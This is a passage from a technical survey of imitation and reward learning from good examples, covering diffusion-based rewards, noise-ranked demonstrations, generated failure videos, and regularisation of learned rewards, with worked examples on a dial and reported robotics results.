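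Whether a sample should be treated as a reward maximum therefore depends on how the demonstrator produced it. In the 100-dial example, suppose the true reward is −½‖x‖² and the probability of each combination is proportional to exp(βr), where β is the person's reliability. The average distance from the peak is about √(100/β), and the average loss of reward is 50/β. At β = 1, the average loss is 50. At β = 100, the person is about 1 unit from the peak and loses only 0.5 on average, so treating the sample as a maximum does little harm. The log density is on average 50 below its maximum in both cases, so we can't infer the person's reliability from this gap.

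The assumption that a sample is a peak is thus reasonable when the sample results from thorough optimisation, such as a fully trained neural network or a practised driver's way of taking a turn. It is a poor assumption when the demonstrator makes small mistakes in many dimensions, although the peak of the log density is still worth finding in that case. When the demonstrator wants variety, or when examples are common for reasons unrelated to quality, as with photographs, the peak may be a spurious maximum.

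### Comparing the expert's density with the agent's

An agent won't settle at the single most probable state if its reward also depends on how often it visits that state. *Diffusing States and Matching Scores* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses such a reward in a method called SMILING, which needs the expert's states but not the actions.

SMILING first trains a diffusion model on the expert's states. In each later round, it trains a second one on states from all the agent's previous policies. To evaluate a state, it adds noise and asks both models to predict the noise. The reward is

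(error of the agent's model) − (error of the expert's model), averaged over many noise samples.

A state gets a high reward if the expert's model has a low error on it and the agent's model has a high one. As in GAIL, the reward for a state falls as the agent visits it more often. Once the agent's state distribution matches the expert's, ideal models of the two make the same errors, so the final reward is no more useful to a new agent than a converged discriminator.

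The difference is that each model is trained on an ordinary prediction problem, not adversarially against the agent. A simpler design would estimate both gradients and measure the distance between them, but Wu and colleagues show that the errors could then be unbounded, because the expert's model can be arbitrarily wrong on states the expert never visits. Subtracting one model's prediction error from the other's limits the error that comes from estimating the agent's own gradient.

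They also argue that gradients can be easier to represent than a discriminator. If the expert's and the agent's states both follow Gaussian distributions, each gradient is a linear function of the state, but the ideal discriminator p/(p + q) is not. To test this, they removed the nonlinear parts from the networks on a simulated cheetah running task. The discriminator-based method, DAC, got notably worse, while SMILING remained more effective. In their theory, if either the expert's or the agent's total cost varies little between attempts, the error due to limited expert data falls in proportion to 1/N rather than 1/√N, where N is the number of expert samples. A hundred times as much data would then reduce that error a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

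The main experiments covered six simulated control tasks, four of them with a humanoid robot. The expert provided five episodes per task, or 5,000 states. SMILING reached the expert's performance and beat every other method on five tasks. On the sixth, sitting down, no method reached the expert, though SMILING learned fastest. DAC learned the running task faster at first, but its performance began to fluctuate heavily after 2 million steps. SMILING and DAC used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and equally large networks, so the comparison between them is a fair test of the reward.

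### One reward at several levels of blur

*Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward independent of the agent. It trains an energy network on recordings of human motion with different amounts of noise added, and flips the sign of the output so that higher values mean closer to the data. The network's input is a pair of successive states, so the agent has to reproduce the movement, not just the poses.

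With a lot of noise, the reward should rise towards the data even from the clumsy movements of an untrained agent, while with little noise it should distinguish good imitations from nearly good ones. NEAR therefore starts with the most noise, moves down a level when the agent's average return has risen by a set percentage, and goes back a level if the return falls by that much. On the dial, the agent at 10 would first get a reward with a broad hump that leads it down the dial, and later a more precise one.

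The implementation differs somewhat from this description. A single network supplies every level, and Diwan and colleagues divide its output by σ. Changing the level therefore scales the reward without changing how it ranks movements, which may help explain why switching levels made little difference to walking and running. Switching did seem to help with a crane pose, where the error fell from 1.38 to 0.94, although results at the fixed level varied widely.

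The experiments compared NEAR with AMP, an adversarial method, in five runs per motion. The table gives the average error in body position after the movements are aligned in time.

| Motion | Recordings | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Mummy-style walk | 1 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
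| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

NEAR came closer than AMP to the expert's smoothness on four of the six motions, but its poses were clearly worse when it had only one recording. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to NEAR having to estimate a whole distribution from so little data, whereas AMP's discriminator only has to distinguish two sets. NEAR may still be worth using when recordings are plentiful, because its reward doesn't change with the agent.

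They also report that returns often dropped when the noise level changed, and that both methods can get stuck in local optima when the data contain the same movements in both directions. If moving from one pose to another is as common as moving back, an agent could presumably earn a high reward by rocking between the two poses.

### Reading a reward from a diffusion policy

Many robots already learn diffusion policies, which start with a random action and denoise it step by step until it resembles what the expert would do in the current state. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that these denoising steps contain information about the expert's preferences.

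Suppose the expert chooses actions as in the soft model of the section on inverse reinforcement learning, with a temperature α that controls how random the choices are:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Z(s).

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient with respect to the action removes Z(s), because it depends only on the state. This leaves

∇ₐQ(s, a) = α ∇ₐ ln π(a|s).

In the limit of zero noise, a diffusion policy learns the gradient on the right. Integrating this gradient from one action to another therefore shows how much better the second action is. If the gradient is off by at most η, the difference between the two actions' log probabilities is off by at most η times the distance between them, so comparisons of similar actions are the most reliable.

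This works only if the learned slopes are the gradient of some function. Suppose an action has two parts, x and y, and the network gives a slope of −y in the x direction and x in the y direction. Moving anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1 is then uphill all the way. Each lap gains 2π but returns to the same action, so the slopes can't give a consistent ranking of actions. In a gradient, the x slope must change with y at the same rate as the y slope changes with x, but here the rates are −1 and 1. A standard diffusion policy can have this flaw because its network outputs the slopes directly. Ji and colleagues' version, EnergyFlow, outputs a single energy E(s, a) and computes the slopes from it, so they always form a gradient.

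The result is Q, shifted by an unknown amount c(s) in each state, rather than the reward. It can therefore rank actions within a state but can't rank states. Q also depends on how actions worked in the original environment, so it could mislead an agent after a change like the rewired dial. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown amounts can change which policy is best. To remove these amounts, they reward an action by how much lower its energy is than the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state.

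They trained agents for 200,000 steps on two simulated robot tasks. With the raw energy as reward, performance stopped improving early. They suggest the agent was staying in common states instead of making progress, like the robot that never turns its key. The centred version performed almost as well as a hand-designed reward that gave feedback at every step. Adding a reward for completing the task worked best, but that requires a way to recognise success.

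The centred reward can still favour some states for the wrong reason. Suppose an action a is a single number, the best action is 0 and the energy is ka²/2, where k measures how precisely the expert acted. Random actions with a standard deviation of 1 have an average energy of k/2, so the best action gets a reward of k/2. This reward is 50 per step in a state with k = 100 but 0.5 in one with k = 1, regardless of which state is closer to the goal. An agent might learn to stay in states where the expert had to be careful.

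As a policy, EnergyFlow succeeded on 93.8 per cent of attempts across five tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, compared with 91.2 per cent for a standard diffusion policy, 66.5 per cent for NEAR and 61.7 per cent for *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*. These figures mostly measure imitation, so they are weak evidence of the reward's quality. A more relevant test used the energy as a reward at different noise levels. On the Square task, agents trained on this reward succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time when the noise was about 0.01 standard deviations of the expert's actions, but only 72.6 per cent when it was about 0.32.

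## Making worse examples out of good ones

If we assume that most changes to good behaviour make it worse, we can produce bad examples by adding random actions to a demonstration, playing its video backwards or stopping the video before the task is done. Wolf and colleagues trained a network to search for bad examples close to the good ones, but using a fixed set of changes is simpler and can also let us judge which of two altered copies is worse. The risk is that the reward function learns to recognise only those kinds of damage.

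### Ranking runs by their noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions. It then runs this policy many times, replacing a share ε of its actions with random ones. On Atari games, ε was 2, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, with 20 runs at each level. D-REX ranks every run above all the noisier ones, fits a reward network to these rankings, and trains a new agent on the learned reward.

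Let R(τ) be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the states in run τ. For each pair in which τ has less noise than τ′, the loss is

−ln [exp R(τ) / (exp R(τ) + exp R(τ′))].

A constant reward gives two runs of equal length the same total, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. A reward that scores the cleaner run 2 points higher has a loss of 0.13. The rankings therefore rule out the constant reward, even though nobody has labelled any run as bad.

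When runs differ in length, a constant reward per step can rank many of them correctly, because cleaner runs often last longer. Brown and colleagues checked for this by training other agents with a reward of 1 for every step they survived. D-REX did better than these agents on every game except Pong.

### Why the agent can beat the demonstrator

Suppose the owner always leaves the dial at 7, and the noisy clone picks a random setting from 0 to 10 with probability ε. The clone's average setting is 7 − 2ε, so noisier runs have lower settings on average. If the reward has to be proportional to the setting, the reward learned from the rankings increases with the setting, and the agent turns the dial to 10. This is an improvement if the owner wanted the highest setting and stopped short, but a mistake if 7 was best. If each setting can have its own reward, the reward learned from the same rankings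 peaks at 7, and the agent merely copies the owner.

Random actions often push performance in one direction. A running robot slows down and falls over more as its actions become noisier, so a reward network may learn that speed and balance are good. Its reward may then keep rising at speeds the demonstrator never reached, which puts the demonstration on a slope of the learned reward instead of at a local maximum. A feature that is equally common at every noise level gets no weight, which helps if the feature is irrelevant but hurts if it matters.

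Brown and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees an improvement. It applies when the learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1:

J* − J_D > d + 2e/(1 − γ).

Here J* is the best possible total reward, and J_D is the demonstrator's total reward. The term e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and d is the largest difference between the new agent's and the best policy's totals for any feature. With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator must fall short of the best policy by more than 2 points. A weak demonstrator is therefore easier to beat, but checking the condition requires knowing the true reward.

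The demonstrations in the experiments came from partly trained agents. D-REX received one demonstration for each of two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and ten for each Atari game.

| Task | Best demonstration | Clone | GAIL | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | −116 | 85 | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 30 | 0.3 | 95 |
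| Enduro | 134 | 83 | 62 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 1,014 | 738 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 530 | 554 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 426 | 365 | 1,123 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, which is strong evidence that spoiled copies can provide information that the demonstrations alone don't. But each score comes from the best of three training runs, chosen using the true reward, which someone with only demonstrations wouldn't have. The Q*bert agent also got its score from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, so its result is a success only if the demonstrator wanted a high score rather than to see the game played properly.

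### How much worse is a noisier run?

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show what this leaves out. Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the total rewards of three runs, from the least noise to the most. With r₁ and r₃ fixed, the ranking loss is lowest when

r₁ − r₂ = r₂ − r₃.

The middle run therefore gets a reward halfway between the other two, however much noise it contains. If the clean run gets 10 and the fully random one gets 0, a run with 1 per cent noise gets 5, and so does a run with 50 per cent noise. The proof assumes the three totals can vary independently, but a real network has to give similar rewards to similar states, so it would probably distort the rewards less.

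Chen and colleagues measured how performance falls with noise in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. An S-shaped curve fitted the results closely:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀,

where η is the share of random actions and the other four letters are fitted numbers. With c = 10, k = −10, x₀ = 0.5 and y₀ = 0, a run with 1 per cent noise gets 9.93 and a run with 50 per cent gets 5. On average, such curves explained 99.6 per cent of the variation in performance, compared with 81.2 per cent for D-REX's equal steps.

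Their method first uses AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier, to get a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations. It adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting runs with the rough reward, and fits the curve to these scores. It then trains a new reward network so that the total reward of each run matches the curve at that run's noise level. The curve smooths out errors in the rough reward, but it can't correct a rough reward that consistently gives the wrong behaviour higher scores.

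AIRL's reward is most reliable on behaviour like the current policy's, so it is less reliable for scoring much noisier runs. Chen and colleagues therefore add noise to the policy during AIRL training too, and call this version Noisy-AIRL. The table shows how well the final rewards correlated with the true reward, by the policy that produced the noisy runs and the method used to fit the reward to them.

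| Source of the noisy runs | Fitted to | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Rankings (D-REX) | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| Clone | Curve | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
| Noisy-AIRL | Rankings | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| Noisy-AIRL | Curve | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The curve made little difference with runs from the clone. On Hopper, most of the improvement came from the better runs, since even the rankings reached 0.880 with them. On Ant, both changes were necessary. The objection to ranks is therefore correct, but it explains only part of D-REX's weakness in these tests.

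Agents trained on the full method's rewards scored between 2.6 and 3.4 times the demonstrations' average, while D-REX's agents scored between 1.4 and 1.9 times. For both methods, Chen and colleagues picked, out of five attempts, the learned reward that correlated best with the true reward, which again requires knowing the true reward.

They also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five deliberately mediocre demonstrations. The robot's successful returns were 32 per cent faster than the demonstrations, and the ball accelerated downwards 14 per cent more strongly, a sign of more spin. The robot returned the ball 75 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for AIRL. The comparison of speed and spin used only ten successful strokes, but the test needed no hand-written reward, and the measurements of the ball did not depend on the learned reward.

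### Playing a success backwards

Editing an existing video is easier and safer than running a noisy policy on a real robot. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to predict how much of a task is complete from the instruction and the video up to the current frame. For frame t of a successful recording with T frames, the correct output is t/T. A model trained only on such recordings may learn that progress always increases, so it could keep raising the reward while the robot fails.

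ReWiND plays some recordings forwards to a random frame and then backwards for a while. If a 100-frame video of a robot picking up a cup runs to frame 60 and then back to frame 40, the target progress rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. The reversed part looks like the robot dropping the cup. ReWiND also pairs videos with the wrong instructions and trains the model to predict zero progress for these pairs.

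Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model on failed, nearly successful and successful runs of 17 simulated tasks that were not in its training data. The rank correlation between the model's ranking of the runs and the correct one was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. The best earlier method reached 0.47. This is direct evidence that the reversed videos help the model rank failures it was not trained on, at least in simulation.

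New agents then learned eight unfamiliar simulated tasks with a success rate of 79 per cent, about twice that of the best alternative. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12 to 68 per cent. In these tests, the agent also received a bonus whenever it succeeded, and on the real robot a person had to judge whether it had. The bonus alone led to almost no success in simulation, so the success came mostly from the learned reward, but the complete system did not learn from good examples alone.

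A rewound video contains only frames from a success, in reverse order. If we record the owner turning the dial from 10 to 7, the rewound video shows it going back up to 8 and 9, so the model learns that turning it back up loses progress. But no frame shows the dial at 6 or 5. Similarly, rewinding a successful pour shows nuts flying back into the cup, which won't happen in practice, and leaves out possible failures such as nuts landing on the table.

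### Changing the instruction or cutting the video short

*RoboReward* creates failures in two other ways. The first keeps the video and changes the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the video is a success for that task, a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf", and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". The second keeps the instruction and cuts off the end of the video, so the task is only partly done. The reward model scores the whole recording from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success).

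A series of language models describes each video, then plans and writes instructions that should earn scores of 1 to 4. GPT-5 mini then checks every new example and rejects those whose score looks wrong. The full dataset has 54,135 examples. The paper describes all of them as automatically generated, but its breakdown includes 9,337 real runs that people had scored, taken from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites test robot policies.

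A person checked each of the 2,831 examples in the benchmark. The larger of the two trained models, with 8 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.665 points on the five-point scale, the lowest of the 22 models tested. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.691, and the model that *RoboReward* started from had an error of 0.892. GPT-5 mini may have ranked high partly because the benchmark included only examples whose scores it had agreed with.

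The researchers also removed the generated failures from the training data of the smaller model:

| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No generated failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on generated failures greatly reduced the error on the whole benchmark but made no meaningful difference on RoboArena. *RoboReward* attributes this to coverage, since RoboArena uses one kind of robot and the rest of the benchmark covers many. But RoboArena's failures are also real, while those in the rest of the benchmark were made by the same methods as the generated failures in the training data. All three models had also trained on RoboArena's real failures. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on generated failures and tested on RoboArena, which would show how far generated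 failures can replace real ones.

The strongest evidence for the method comes from a real robot arm that practised two new tasks. It received its reward from a person or from one of two models. The table shows its success rate over 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 5% | 10% |
| *RoboReward* | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
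| Person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, once scored a robot's attempts to open a drawer by giving 5 out of 5 to a run that left it closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. *RoboReward* was much more useful, even though it wasn't trained on either task. The test covered only two short tasks with 20 attempts each, so we can't tell how well it would work on harder ones. Its training data also included real failures.

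### Are invented failures enough?

Tian and colleagues argue that edited successes can't represent the mistakes a robot makes when it reacts to the results of its own actions. As the first section described, the three reward models they tested agreed with human rankings much less often on tool use than on picking and placing. In one recording, a robot pouring nuts spills some outside the plate, and ReWiND's reward keeps rising.

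Of the three models, only ReWiND had trained on edited successes. GVL prompts a general model, here GPT-5, to score shuffled video frames, and Robo-Dopamine learned from estimates of progress. All three did worse on harder tasks, so the decline can't be attributed to edited successes in particular. There is also less evidence for the hard tasks, since the data include 427 pick-and-place tasks but only 47 involving tools and 30 involving pouring.

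Tian and colleagues tested whether real failures help by adding information about them to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of failures improved accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but not on the hardest ones. Adding a reward for each moment of a failed run improved accuracy by about 10 per cent even on tool use and pouring.

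The researchers had no true moment-by-moment rewards, so they had GVL score a pair of runs ten times, kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference, and used the scores for the worse run. The last condition therefore added human judgements as well as failures. No condition added videos of successes instead, which would have shown whether the model simply benefits from more examples. The test makes it plausible that real failures would improve a reward model's training, but the researchers did not retrain a model.

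Tian and colleagues also consider using a reward model's uncertainty estimates to make an agent discount high rewards for unfamiliar behaviour. They argue that these estimates are hard to calibrate from good examples alone, because such examples can't be used to measure how often the model gives high rewards to bad behaviour.

Training on real failures also has limits. Liang and colleagues report that VLAC-Cut, a reward model trained on real runs with failures and recoveries, was the best specialised single-camera model at detecting losses of progress, but it detected few of the cases where a robot undid something it had already achieved. They also found that general vision-language models detect a dropped object far more often than an object put in the wrong place, so different kinds of failure may need different labels.

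Two newer methods try to make invented failures more realistic. *DenseReward* (2026) generates collisions, missed grasps and drops in a physics simulator, so the robot's actions have believable results. *FailureGen* (2026) starts from real failures and uses a video-prediction network to show the same faulty movement in other scenes. In a preliminary test, a failure detector trained on both real and generated videos found 33 of 36 failures, compared with 28 for one trained on the real videos alone. Tian and colleagues themselves recommend combining real and generated failures, so the disagreement is mainly about whether failures can be generated from successes alone.

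### Scoring each movement against a predicted success

In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a network only on successful recordings, with no real or invented failures. The network learns to predict what the scene should look like half a second later, given the instruction and the four most recent frames. A network that always gave the same output would predict badly, so this training can't collapse as it can for a classifier trained only on good examples.

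Dream2Reward represents each frame as a long list of numbers, z. Let v be the predicted change in z over the half-second and u the change that actually happens. The direction term is the cosine of the angle between them:

a = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

It is 1 if the scene changes in the predicted direction, 0 if the change is at right angles to it, and −1 if it is the exact opposite. The magnitude term is

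m = exp(−|ln(‖v‖/‖u‖)|),

which is simply the shorter length divided by the longer one. The reward is

am − 0.3(1 − m),

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Multiplying the terms means that a high reward requires both the right direction and the right distance.

| What happens | a | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted movement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right direction, half or twice the distance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
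| Right distance, at right angles | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing moves | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Right distance, opposite direction | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The predicted movement is therefore always the only one that earns the maximum reward. D-REX's agent can gain by running faster than the demonstrator, but under this reward an agent that does everything twice as fast loses most of its reward. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the network still makes one fixed prediction each time, and the reward penalises the other route even though it is valid.

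The formula can also reward an agent for repeatedly undoing and redoing a finished task. On the click-by-click dial, a perfect predictor forecasts that the dial will move from 8 to 7 and then stay there. Moving from 8 to 7 gives a reward of 1, staying at 7 gives 0, and moving back from 7 to 8 gives −0.3. An agent could therefore collect 0.7 every two steps by going back and forth. Ending the episode at the first success would prevent this.

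Zhang and colleagues tested Dream2Reward on 400 recordings of a real robot, 234 successes and 166 failures. The AUC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, was 0.95, compared with 0.93 for Robometer and 0.41 for Robo-Dopamine. However, people controlled the robot in 200 of the 234 successes, while a trained policy produced every failure. A score that detected only human control would rank those 200 successes above every failure and order the other 34 at random relative to the failures, for an AUC of 0.93. The test therefore can't show how well Dream2Reward detects success itself.

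A test on RoboArena avoids this problem because policies produced all the runs. Zhang and colleagues centred each model's rewards on its median for the task, then measured the share of steps in poorly rated runs with rewards below zero. The share was 74.5 per cent for Dream2Reward, 41.3 per cent for Robometer and 6.1 per cent for Robo-Dopamine. An uninformative reward that varied from step to step would fall below zero about half the time, so Dream2Reward seems to detect some real failures without having been trained on any.

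In simulation, agents trained on Dream2Reward learned to close a drawer and a microwave almost every time, while agents trained on Robo-Dopamine learned neither. For the microwave, Zhang and colleagues looked at the 20 per cent of saved agents with the highest learned rewards. With Dream2Reward these agents always succeeded, but with Robo-Dopamine they succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time, so maximising Robo-Dopamine's reward had led them away from the task. The experiment covered only these two tasks and did not include ReWiND or RoboReward.

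The last test used four harder tasks on a real robot, such as opening a bag and putting a package inside. For each task, the reward models scored 50 demonstrations and 50 of the robot's own runs, and Zhang and colleagues used the scores to improve a policy trained to copy the demonstrations. In 200 attempts per method, the robot succeeded 69 times with Dream2Reward, 56 with Robometer, 45 with Robo-Dopamine and 34 with copying alone. The improvement over copying is too large to be due to chance. The lead over Robometer is less certain, since two equally good methods would differ by at least 13 successes about one time in six. However, Dream2Reward came first on all four tasks.

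## Regularisation and the shape of the learned reward

Every method so far determines the reward at a limited number of states, but the agent will visit many others. The reward at those other states depends on regularisation, meaning any added penalty, constraint or prior that favours some of the reward functions that fit the data over others. Regularisation affects how many peaks the reward has and how far from a peak an agent can be and still reach it.

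### Bumps on the dial

A simple way to turn good examples into a reward is to put a bell-shaped bump on each example and add up the bumps. For a dial that can stop anywhere, with examples at 2, 3 and 7 and bumps of width h, the reward is

r(x) = exp(−(x − 2)²/2h²) + exp(−(x − 3)²/2h²) + exp(−(x − 7)²/2h²).

| Width h | Peaks | Reward at 2 | At 2.5 | At 7 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2, 3 and 7 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
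| 1 | 2.5 and 7 | 1.61 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 1.93 | 2.02 | 1.18 | 0.33 |

A bell curve of width h bends downwards within h of its centre and upwards further out. Two equal bumps therefore have a dip between them only if the halfway point is more than h from each centre, which means the centres must be more than 2h apart. The bumps at 2 and 3 are 1 apart, so they merge once h reaches 0.5. The bump at 7 stops being a separate peak when h reaches about 1.7.

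With a width of 0.3, we assume that a setting of 4 is almost worthless, even though it is next to one the owner liked. With a width of 1, we assume that good settings come in ranges, and that 2.5 is better than anything the owner chose. We also chose to add the bumps. If we used the highest bump at each point instead of the sum, 2, 3 and 7 would remain peaks of equal height at any width, and a larger width would only make the valleys shallower.

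More examples don't necessarily remove unwanted peaks. In *On the number of modes of Gaussian kernel density estimators*, Geshkovski, Rigollet and Sun (2024) put Gaussian bumps on random samples from a single bell curve, so the result should have had one peak. In simulations with 1,000 and 10,000 samples, halving the width of the bumps roughly doubled the number of peaks. They prove that, over a wide range of widths, most of the peaks lie towards the edges, where the samples are too sparse for their bumps to blend together. An agent that found one of these peaks would have found an isolated example rather than something the owner especially preferred.

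### Peaks where there are no examples

On a line, Gaussian bumps of equal width never produce more peaks than there are examples, and widening them never adds a peak. This does not hold for every shape. *Bump hunting with non-Gaussian kernels* describes a case in which two examples produce three peaks when the width is between half the distance between them and the full distance. For example, if we centre the bump 1 − (distance/0.7)² on settings 2 and 3 and cut each bump off where it reaches zero, the sum has a third peak at 2.5, with a height of 0.98.

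In two or more dimensions, even a sum of Gaussian bumps can have more peaks than bumps. Okuno and Kabata (2026), in *On Mixtures of Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Densities*, describe a "ghost" peak at the centre of an equilateral triangle with an equal bump at each corner. The four peaks coexist only when the triangle's sides are between about 2.34 and 2.45 times the bumps' width. When the sides are 2.4 widths long, the ghost peak is about 1 per cent lower than the other three. Okahara and Kobayashi (2026), in *Three Homoscedastic Gaussian Components Have at Most Four Modes*, proved that three such bumps have at most four peaks in any number of dimensions, even if their heights differ. If the bumps are round, a fourth peak is possible only when all the triangle's angles are less than 90 degrees.

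Three examples rarely form the kind of triangle that creates an extra peak, but extra peaks are more likely in larger sets. Okuno and Kabata cite a construction in which 3ᵐ bumps produce about 4ᵐ peaks, so 729 examples could produce about 4,096. This is an extreme case, but it shows that smoothing can create spurious maxima even when every example is good.

### Penalties on weights and rewards

Most learned rewards come from neural networks, which have no explicit bump width. The usual penalty on a network's weights adds λΣw² to the loss, where λ sets the strength. To see what this does, suppose we have one success example at 7 and one agent state at 10, and the discriminator is

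D(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(w(x − 8.5))).

The weight w controls how sharply the score falls. Without a penalty, a larger w always reduces the loss, so training keeps increasing w and the score approaches a step function.

| Penalty λ | Fitted w | D(7) | D(8) | D(9) | D(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

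With λ = 0.1, every click from 10 towards 7 earns a higher score. With no penalty, the agent notices no difference between 10 and 9, and with λ = 10 the reward is almost the useless constant one. In all three cases, the score doesn't drop as the agent moves below 7, so nothing stops it from going all the way to 0. The penalty changes how steep the reward is, but only more negative examples below 7 can give it a peak.

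A sparsity penalty, λΣ|R|, drives most rewards to exactly zero, as in Ng and Russell's linear program. Suppose a recording shows the dial at 8 for one second and at 7 for two, and its total reward must be 1. The sparsity penalty assigns 0.5 to 7 and 0 to 8. A squared penalty assigns 0.4 to 7 and 0.2 to 8, which helps an agent at 8 find 7. The sparse reward may transfer better if 8 was only a step on the way to 7, but it is harder to learn from.

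Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, study a squared penalty on the reward at the states and actions that the expert and the agent visit:

(α/2) × [ω E_expert(r²) + (1 − ω) E_agent(r²)].

Here α is the strength of the penalty and ω is the weight on the expert's data. Combining this penalty with one that keeps the policy close to a reference policy gives an error bound proportional to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N is the number of demonstrations. Comparable guarantees without these penalties typically shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√K and 1/√N. The faster bound applies to the regularised objective, not to ordinary imitation performance.

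Zhou and colleagues point out that this penalty limits the size of the reward but does not necessarily make it smooth. If α = 2, ω = ½ and every state can have its own reward, the best reward for a state is (p − q)/(p + q), where p and q are the shares of the expert's and the agent's visits that go to that state. On the whole-number dial, against an agent that picks settings at random, the best reward is 0.57 at 2, 3 and 7 and −1 everywhere else, which has the same spikes as the reward in the first section but different values.

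### Penalties on the slope

A gradient penalty makes the reward change gradually. It picks a random point x̂ on the line between an expert's state and an agent's state and adds

λ(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − k)²

to the loss. Here f is the discriminator's logit, ln(D/(1 − D)), and k is usually 0 or 1. With k = 1, the logit should change by about 1 per unit of distance between good examples and the agent's states. The penalty has no direct effect away from those lines.

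Spectral normalisation instead sets a limit that applies everywhere. It divides each of the network's weight matrices by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch an input. With ordinary activation functions, this guarantees that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖,

which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. If D is 0.9 at setting 7, its logit there is 2.2, so D can't be below 0.77 at 6 or 8, and it can't fall to 0.5 within 2.2 settings. If we divide all the settings by 10, the same limit lets the logit change by only 0.1 per click. The choice of units therefore affects how far a peak reaches, much as the bump width does.

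Both methods assume that states with similar inputs are about equally good. That is reasonable for small arm movements, but a cup just on the table and a cup just off its edge can look very similar without being equally good.

### Less information, smaller networks and less training

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit how much the discriminator can find out about each state. An encoder turns the state x into a noisy code z, and the discriminator sees only z. The loss gains the term

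β(E[KL(E(z|x) ‖ N(0, I))] − I_c),

where E(z|x) is the distribution of codes for x, N(0, I) is a standard Gaussian and I_c is the information limit. Training raises β when the code carries more information than I_c and lowers it when the code carries less.

If half the states come from the expert and half from the agent, telling them apart perfectly takes 1 bit. If the code is limited to 0.5 bits, any classifier that uses only the code must misclassify at least 11 per cent of the states. The encoder therefore has to make the two sets overlap, which turns a sharp boundary into a slope. Adding noise to the input can have the same effect, but the right amount is hard to choose, and the noise may make no difference if the two sets are far apart.

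Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to perform acrobatic movements, including skills learned directly from video. They report much better results than earlier adversarial methods and quality comparable to that achieved with hand-designed rewards. They argue that a bottleneck leads the discriminator to ignore irrelevant details. With the daylight and lamplight photographs, however, the bottleneck's code could keep the lighting and drop the position of the dial, because the lighting separates the two sets better.

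A small network limits the number of peaks directly. Wolf and colleagues proved that a network on a line needs at least 2m − 1 hidden units to have m peaks, so a network with four units can have at most two. With the settings 2, 3 and 7, it would have to cover two of them with one peak or leave one without a peak. Dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs and units during training, makes the network less dependent on any one detail.

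Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of each example, with the loss

average over alterations T of −ln D(T(x)).

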